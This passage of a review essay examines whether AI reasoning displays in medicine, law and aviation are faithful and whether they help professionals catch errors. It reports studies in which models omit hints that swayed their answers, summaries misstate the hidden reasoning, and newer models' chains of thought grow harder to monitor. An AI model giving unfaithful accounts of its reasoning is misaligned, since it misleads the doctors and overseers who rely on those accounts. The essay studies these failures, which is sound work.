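For AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA proposes a principle closer to the FDA's exemption. A tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it should have to qualify if people rely on its outputs without such checks. EASA's version is stricter because it requires the checking to take place, while the FDA's exemption requires only that the software make independent review possible.

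### What medicine and law could adopt

A hospital or court could use this method to decide, for each output, what the professional needs at once, what can wait and what belongs in a log. The anticoagulant tool might show the drug, the dose and a short warning that it assumes the patient takes every tablet. The doctor could open the trial evidence on request, and the log would record the tool's inputs and the doctor's actions. A court's risk tool could warn the judge when a defendant differs from the people researchers tested it on. Wisconsin's written warnings about COMPAS are similar, but they are the same in every case.

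The brief displays depend on training, which makes them harder for other professions to copy safely. Airline pilots in Europe normally have to pass a proficiency check every six months, and controllers must also regularly show that they are still competent. EASA plans to amend the aircrew and controller licensing regulations as part of its AI work, so pilots and controllers could have to understand these tools to keep their licences. A doctor may get one introductory session on a new tool, and a judge may get none. If a hospital adopted the short display without the training, its doctors would have neither the explanation nor the background knowledge meant to replace it.

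What pilots and controllers know about a tool's weaknesses also has to stay correct. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not allow certified systems to keep learning while in use and requires updates to go through a controlled process. Many tools built on language models change whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, so what a doctor has learned about their weaknesses may be wrong a few months later.

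Aviation's logs are useful partly because EU law requires aviation professionals to report many kinds of safety incident, and because official investigations are meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. In medicine, the same kind of log could be used in a malpractice case as evidence that a doctor ignored good advice. A log of what a judge read and when would raise difficult questions about judicial independence. Pilots have similar worries, and the European Cockpit Association wants protection against their data being used to punish them.

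Controllers also find out quickly whether a decision was right, because they can see whether the aircraft stay far enough apart. Procter and colleagues found that controllers lost confidence in a program as they watched it repeat a mistake. A doctor may not learn for years that a patient given the wrong drug had a stroke, and a judge who keeps a defendant in prison never finds out whether that person would have offended if released.

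## Does displayed reasoning show how the AI reached its answer?

EASA wants explanations to be valid but does not suggest how developers could show that they are. An explanation can seem sensible without being faithful, so researchers who study language models have tried several methods in which they change something and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should.

To test whether displayed reasoning is faithful, researchers may add a hint to the question, alter the reasoning the model has written, or remove a fact it cited. No single test covers all four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation. Hint tests mainly check whether the explanation is complete. Altering the reasoning or removing a fact checks whether the stated steps make a difference, and gives some evidence of whether the answer comes from them. Soundness is easier to check,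 because an expert can judge it from the text alone.

### Adding a hint

The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the displayed reasoning mentions the hint. If it gives only other reasons for C, it omits something that probably influenced the answer.

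Older models often gave explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers have also traced what happens inside a model when it is given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, but its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation that happened to arrive at 4.

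More recent models mention hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently mention hints more often.

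How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those presented as an expert's opinion and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A hospital tool is much more likely to receive the last two kinds, since patient records are full of senior doctors' opinions and conclusions from previous visits.

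These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributed the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a particular product's reasoning can be trusted.

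Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user reads. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of the admissions.

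### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi et al., 2026) ran a hint test on three commercial models, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint was an added line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%.

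In the study, no explanation from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini mentioned the wrong hint, while 51% of Claude's did. Claude's answers followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not the explanation mentioned it, so the mention warned the reader but did not improve the answer.

The study asked each model to explain itself in two to four sentences, so it tested a short explanation written for the user. The models' hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hints more often, as in Young's experiment. The results are therefore weak evidence about chains of thought in general but quite good evidence about products that display a brief rationale. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements.

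A clinical tool might well retrieve a letter in which a consultant says they favour a new anticoagulant, but it is unlikely to receive a line announcing the correct answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a similar situation with 15 open models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Among the answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

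All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

The preferences in this study concerned matters such as politics and ethics, so the numbers may not apply to medicine. But every model disclosed least when it read raw documents through software, which is how a tool that searches a patient's record works.

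A model's explanations could be unfaithful even if they referred to every hint. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate of referring to hints does not show that the other steps in the reasoning mattered or that the explanations include every other influence.

### Changing the written reasoning

Testers can also change the reasoning without changing the question. They delete or corrupt one step, let the model continue from the altered text and see whether its answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12.

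If a tester removes a step from the displayed reasoning and the answer stays the same, this suggests the step was unnecessary, but it does not prove that the model did not use the step when it was there. Models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and if the tester blocks one, another can take over. A changed answer can also mislead. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that oddity could affect the answer more than the missing step does.

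In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) avoided some of these problems when they tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that answer questions about scans. After a model wrote its reasoning, another program changed exactly one clinical detail, for instance from "present" to "absent", and worked out which answer the edited reasoning implied. The researchers then checked whether the model switched to that particular answer, a stricter test than checking whether its answer changed at all.

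Bhowal and Mahanta supplied the edited text in two ways. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When they presented it as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. LLaVA-Med's answers therefore seem to depend on its reasoning in most cases under the first method, but in only a minority under the second. Bhowal and Mahanta consider the first method the stronger test because it does not mark the text as somebody else's claim, and it is also closer to how the models normally work.

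The scan itself had not changed, so a model that rechecked it and rejected the false detail would have given a better answer but scored as less faithful. Still, the result gives radiologists a reason to read such reasoning. If the text describes a mass that is not there, the answer probably depends on that mistake. This inference is weakest for mistakes about left and right, which affected both models' answers less than any other kind of edit.

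### Removing a cited fact

The third kind of test applies the erasure method for heat maps to the facts that a model cites in its explanation. The tester removes a cited fact from the question and, if the answer stays the same, counts that fact as one the model did not need.

Afolabi and colleagues tested this with their 100 exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a phrase copied from the question. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time, which changed the answer for 10% of steps with ChatGPT-5, 11% with Gemini and 12% with Claude.

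The researchers removed evidence from the question and the model then reasoned afresh, although the paper presents this as removing steps from the chain of thought. Sometimes they removed little evidence. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, and large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so an unchanged answer would reveal very little.

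Afolabi and colleagues also found that blanking out a phrase corrected 14% to 31% of wrong answers but made only 5% to 11% of right answers wrong. If removing a phrase corrects an answer, the phrase must have affected that answer, even if it was misleading, so this result does not support their view that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. The figures for wrong answers also come from only about 8 to 14 questions per model.

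Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned the method into a score. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to name the main clinical concepts behind its answers. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

Their worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which finding doctors would most likely make next, and GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts, and the researchers removed them one at a time:

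| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defects | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the facial features and the mother's substance use were justifications added afterwards. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts passed the test.

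The method removes explicit mentions of a concept from the question, but the example case, as printed in the paper, mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor underactive parathyroid glands. Both are the model's conclusions. It is unclear what the researchers removed, or why the answer changed. If only the three concepts that appear in the case counted, the score would be 1/3, or about 0.33.

### Why a low score need not mean an unfaithful explanation

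The case of the boy with silver hair shows the main difficulty. Suppose a paediatrician diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, and cites the hair and the white blood cells, either of which would have been enough to pick this diagnosis from the five options. If a tester hides each finding in turn, the paediatrician still has the other. The diagnosis never changes, so the score is 0/2, even though the paediatrician used both findings and reported both honestly.

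The test measures whether each fact was necessary on its own, but a faithful explanation can include facts that were not. Hiding the hair and the cells together would show whether the answer depended on at least one of them. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their score and, like Afolabi's team, recommend that future studies remove several items at once.

A score can also be too high. If a model's confidence in an answer is low, almost any edit might change that answer, whether or not the missing fact was important. Bolla and colleagues' data suggest that this happened. In a separate test, they reworded each question three times, intending to keep all the clinical details, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. The table compares the two results.

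| Model | Removals of a cited concept that changed the answer | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a fact the model had named as important. The comparison is rough because rewording alters more of the text and may sometimes have lost information. In the newborn case, the rewording that changed the answer seems to have replaced the specific facial defects with "distinct facial features". Still, removing some of the supposedly causal concepts probably changed the answer only because the text was edited. A fairer test would also remove details the model did not cite and subtract the changes this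 caused.

### Do correct answers have worse explanations?

Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers had an average score of 0.212 and incorrect answers 0.398, which they call a correctness paradox. They suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible medical reasons. This could be true because the exam questions are public, and a model that had memorised an answer during training would keep giving it whichever cited fact was removed.

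Redundant clues would produce the same pattern even if the displayed reasoning were faithful. Easy questions tend to contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so models usually answer them correctly, even after one clue is removed. Consistent with this, scores were much lower on easy questions. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions.

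Instability probably contributes too. Models gave less consistent answers on the questions where they scored highest, as one would expect if they were guessing and each edit made them guess again. Wrong answers would then score well simply because the models were guessing again.

The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the paradox is not good evidence that correct answers come with less faithful reasons, and it does not show that those reasons are faithful either. A low score could reflect a memorised answer, a shortcut or a faithful list of overlapping clues, and a doctor would want to treat these very differently.

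There is little other clinical evidence on this question. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the available ways of evaluating clinical reasoning and judged faithfulness to be the weakest area. They found only one clinical study that tested for causes by removing information, and it used multiple-choice questions. Bolla and colleagues ran another such study, also with exam questions. Real patient records are longer and more repetitive, and they do not come with five answer options, so redundancy would be an even bigger problem.

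### Is an omission the same as a false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and a short text has to leave most of it out. An explanation that never mentions the hint may still correctly describe part of that computation.

They repeated the usual test on three small open models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it. In the failed cases, they then replaced all the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in up to 60% of these cases for one model, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. The share was much lower for some of the other models and hints.

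Zaman and Srivastava next generated 128 explanations for each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% with 16 explanations for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They conclude that many explanations that seem unfaithful are just incomplete. But when they put the hint in a hidden data tag or marked the suggested option with a black square, generating more explanations made little difference.

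Someone who reads only one explanation may be unlikely to learn of the hint, even when at least one of 16 explanations probably mentions it. If each explanation independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A doctor who read only one would still miss the hint nine times out of ten.

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect on the answer into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. They measured the direct part by adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured the other part by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model had written with it. In many of their experiments, that reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even though it never mentioned the hint.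 The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and didn't just justify a decision already made.

In the anticoagulant example, a consultant's letter would have led the model to write about the kidneys, and that passage would then have helped produce the recommendation. The passage would be a real cause of the advice, but the doctor would not know about the letter.

Part of this disagreement is about what "unfaithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues include omitting a critical factor, while Zaman and Srivastava use the word more narrowly. It helps to distinguish necessity from completeness, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) does in showing that a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer and still omit relevant information from the question.

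The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one is useful to developers, because asking for longer explanations might fix the first but not the second. It helps the doctor much less. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation false, but the omitted factor may be the one that would have changed the doctor's mind.

### Newer models may need the written steps less

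None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. Even Bolla and colleagues' study, from September 2026, used GPT-4o-mini and other models that were far from the best available. The main evidence about the newest models comes from their developers, and it concerns a slightly different property, monitorability, which is whether someone reading the raw chain of thought can detect misbehaviour.

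That evidence suggests, worryingly, that newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. OpenAI also said the model could complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

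Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators of monitorability, including the model's scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all five. Most of what they do publish comes from private evaluations that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that hard problems require the model to use one. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some complex tasks. But the argument no longer applies to a problem once a model can solve it without writing anything down. The best models can probably already choose a common drug for a patient with normal kidneys this way. As models improve, their recommendations may become more reliable while the displayed reasoning becomes a poorer guide to how they were reached.

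The trend is mixed. In Young's tests, the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than DeepSeek-R1. A hospital would have to test the particular model its tool uses, and test again after the developer replaced that model.

### What summarising adds to the problem

Most tests on open models examine the raw chain of thought, but users of commercial products usually see at most a summary. A summary can omit or distort information even if the reasoning behind it was faithful.

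*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that, when Claude models worked on competition mathematics, the displayed summary was about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that some summaries presented a check of an already stated answer as an independent derivation.

The order of the reasoning steps also matters in a clinical tool. Suppose the hidden reasoning began with the new anticoagulant and then only checked for reasons to rule it out. A summary might describe the model as noting the normal kidney function, considering the options and arriving at the drug. Every fact in it would be correct, but the doctor would wrongly think that the tool had compared several drugs.

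An omission may come from the model or from the summarising. If the firm that built the tool receives only the summary, it cannot tell which any better than the doctor can.

### What a reader can infer

Researchers themselves often infer too much from a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers and found no sign that the share whose central claims depended on the chain of thought being accurate fell between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Another 15% of the papers presented the chain of thought to people as an explanation but did not base their methods or safety arguments on it.

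Readers can learn more from what displayed reasoning mentions than from what it leaves out. If the display says that the tool followed a consultant's letter, the doctor knows the letter may have influenced the answer and can look at it. But the doctor learns almost nothing about whether a letter played a part when the display doesn't mention one.

The doctor can still check the kidney result and the dosing rule as supporting evidence. If either is wrong, the recommendation is suspect, because altering a model's reasoning changes its answer in many cases. Even if both are right, the doctor does not know whether the stated argument was the model's main reason.

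Contradictions can also show that the displayed reasoning did not produce the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a calculation in which a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. The final answer was right, but a careful reader could see that the written steps had not produced it. If a clinical tool displayed a similar unexplained change, the clinician would have good reason to work out the dose independently.

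Asking the tool for a second explanation is a weak check on the first. In Bolla and colleagues' study, the models usually repeated their answers but cited largely different concepts each time. Asking a second model has the same weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, though some of that difference may come from different wording for the same concept.

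A more useful check is to change the case and run the tool again. For example, the doctor could add that the patient often skips tablets. If the tool now recommends a different drug, its original advice depended on the false assumption that this patient takes tablets reliably. If it recommends the same drug, the doctor cannot tell whether it took the new information into account, and must decide whether a drug that wears off quickly is safe for someone who misses doses.

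## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Seeing an AI's reasoning might help a professional even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its answer. A doctor might recognise a mistake in the reasoning, or be reminded of something the model left out. Researchers test this by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, with and without an explanation, and comparing their decisions.

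### Image explanations and biased advice

The best-known early experiment tested image-based explanations rather than written reasoning. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw predictions from a standard AI model in some cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in others. About half of the participants also saw explanations of the predictions.

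Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. That small difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with explanations having any effect from a slight harm to a benefit of about 7 points, which still would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

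In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch on an X-ray marks an area that influenced the model's output, but the clinician still has to work out why.

Image explanations have also added little when the AI was mostly right. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

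### When the person knows something the AI does not

Written reasoning is easier to understand than a heat map, so it might be better at helping people catch the AI's mistakes. One experiment closely resembles the anticoagulant case, although it was about hiring.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers decided who should be hired using a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. Participants had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions.

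For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw brief reasoning, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument that all reached the same recommendation.

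In the second half, participants agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. People followed the AI more often when they could see its reasoning, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact.

Learning the personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points among those who saw extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. That gets the direction of the effect right but overstates its size, since all three groups still made a lot of use of the extra information. The gains also compare the second half with the first, when people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate because agreeing with the AI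 was usually sensible. Their smaller gains may partly reflect that better start. The agreement figures do not have this problem.

The study's main weakness is that the participants were not experts and the task was artificial. A doctor who has known a patient for years may hold on to that knowledge more firmly than someone who has just read a rating on a screen. But Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be more easily persuaded by reasoning in their field's technical language. The experiment also made the AI's mistake easier to catch, because the missing fact was on the screen and the researchers had pointed it out. The doctor in the anticoagulant case has to remember the missed tablets without a prompt.

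### Summaries and full reasoning

Shortening the reasoning did not help in the hiring experiment. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared formats closer to those in real products. Its 559 online participants worked on ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test and had to consult an AI model at least once per problem. The models answered only five of the ten correctly.

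| What participants saw | Average score out of 10 | Their own estimate of their score | Trust in the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning, with the answer behind a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Compared with showing only the answer, showing a summary raised trust but did not improve scores. Both groups used GPT-5, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. This comparison is also more relevant to professionals, since most commercial tools show at most a summary.

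The low score with full reasoning is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid that model's answer behind a button to make people engage with the reasoning first. The scores could have been lowered by gpt-oss-20b's writing, the extra step or the length of the text, so the experiment does not show that long reasoning is harmful in itself.

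People in all three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 points when they saw only the AI's answer and by 2.44 points when they saw its full reasoning. They were a little more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but neither kind of reasoning widened that gap. This matters for oversight because professionals who cannot tell which decisions are doubtful do not know which ones to recheck.

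All three groups scored above 5, so people must have corrected some of the AI's errors. However, the scores combine problems the AI got right with problems it got wrong. A summary could have led people to reject some wrong answers and also some right ones, leaving the average about the same.

### Two measures of reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. They did not see the model's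 reasoning, so the study tested only supporting evidence.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group that thought again or read the textbook without CORA, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the tool.

Chanda and colleagues then used two measures developed by Schemmer and colleagues. Both count only decisions in which the physician and the tool initially disagreed and one of them was right:

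- **Adoption of correct advice** (relative AI reliance) is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong switched to the tool's correct answer. This happened in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%.
- **Resistance to wrong advice** (relative self-reliance) is the share of cases in which a physician who was right kept that answer when the tool was wrong. This happened in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

A physician who accepted every suggestion from the tool would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who ignored it would score the reverse. These physicians were therefore using some judgement, although they missed about a third of the chances to benefit from the tool and gave up about a third of the correct answers it contradicted. Of the 23 correct answers they abandoned, the tool had contradicted 17 and agreed with the other six.

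The results changed sharply depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the tool's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues note that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to establish the answer.

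The citations were useful evidence of whether CORA was right. In a separate analysis of questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support for its answer in the citations, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A doctor who routinely trusted well-supported answers would do well on most questions but would be misled on the few where the citations only seemed to support the answer.

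These figures show an association but do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the tool's answer. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. With only 23 cases, the true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

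Earlier studies that Chanda and colleagues review make a causal effect more believable. In one, citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers chose them at random. In another, heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In a third, flawed advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy even though they had received training in AI. That advice came without displayed evidence, so people can evidently follow bad advice without a persuasive explanation, though having one may make the problem worse.

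### Can people spot a flaw in the reasoning?

A reasoning display can expose a mistake only if the reader notices that something is wrong with the reasoning. People can be very good at this under favourable conditions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them reasoning in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the texts.

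With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed texts and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound ones. They did worse with more elaborate formats, including the most popular one, which presented a plan followed by its execution. With that format, they found only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound texts. A hospital that chose a display based on its doctors' preferences could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

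These texts averaged fewer than four steps, and the participants knew to look for errors. Only some formats included flawed factual questions, so the comparison between formats is uneven. The result shows that people can check a short argument when checking is their task, but a doctor reading a summary between patients works under quite different conditions.

Whether people catch a flaw also depends on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers an image and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI model's moral judgement and its reasoning. The researchers had altered much of the reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

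Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was sound, the share who actually noticed a missing step was probably below 39.4%. Those who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

This suggests that the doctor in the anticoagulant case may miss the error, because the only fault in the displayed reasoning is an omission. Omissions were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in model reasoning that had not been deliberately altered. However, moral judgements are an unusual test, because people reasonably disagree about them and may think a missing step is too obvious to state. Experts reading about their own field might notice more omissions.

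Participants were also less likely to report errors when the reasoning sounded confident. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when it used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". The confident wording did not make them report more trust in the AI. It seems to have made them less critical without their noticing, so a survey of users' trust would not have revealed the problem.

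*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on decisions. Its 68 online participants saw answers to factual questions with sound or flawed reasoning, and with or without a closing sentence about how certain the model was. Participants accepted 96% of answers that ended with a confident sentence and 84% of those that ended with an uncertain one. Flawed reasoning reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%. It made little difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

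The drop from 94% to 86% suggests that flawed reasoning makes people more cautious, but their caution could be misplaced. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the reasoning places Miami in California, yet the answer correctly states that Miami is not on the West Coast. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have been wrong. Such cases are probably common, since *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of models' reasoning on mathematics and science questions, found that faulty steps seldom affected the final answer. A faulty step is a good reason to check the answer, but it does not show that the answer is wrong.

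### Experts with little time

A more basic problem with long reasoning in a clinic is that nobody may have time to read it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and their clinicians received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses.

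The researchers withheld AMIE's reasoning from the clinicians, mainly because it was too long to review before an appointment. Even without the reasoning to read, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary. In some cases the reason may have been a late email, since the system was separate from the clinic's records.

Brodeur and colleagues also argue that the reasoning would probably not have improved the clinicians' diagnoses. The model became more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis, so a clinician could not have used that confidence to recognise a bad list. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by showing the reasoning to anyone. It is also based only on the model's confidence, and a clinician might still have found a factual mistake in the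 reasoning.

Experts can sometimes improve on poor advice without seeing any reasons for it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option. The AI model performed well on sepsis patients in general but poorly on complex cases like these.

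One group of physicians saw a single treatment recommended by AI, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendation would have led to one in only 31.8%. Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.9% of decisions when shown options to consider, 42.9% when shown options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI.

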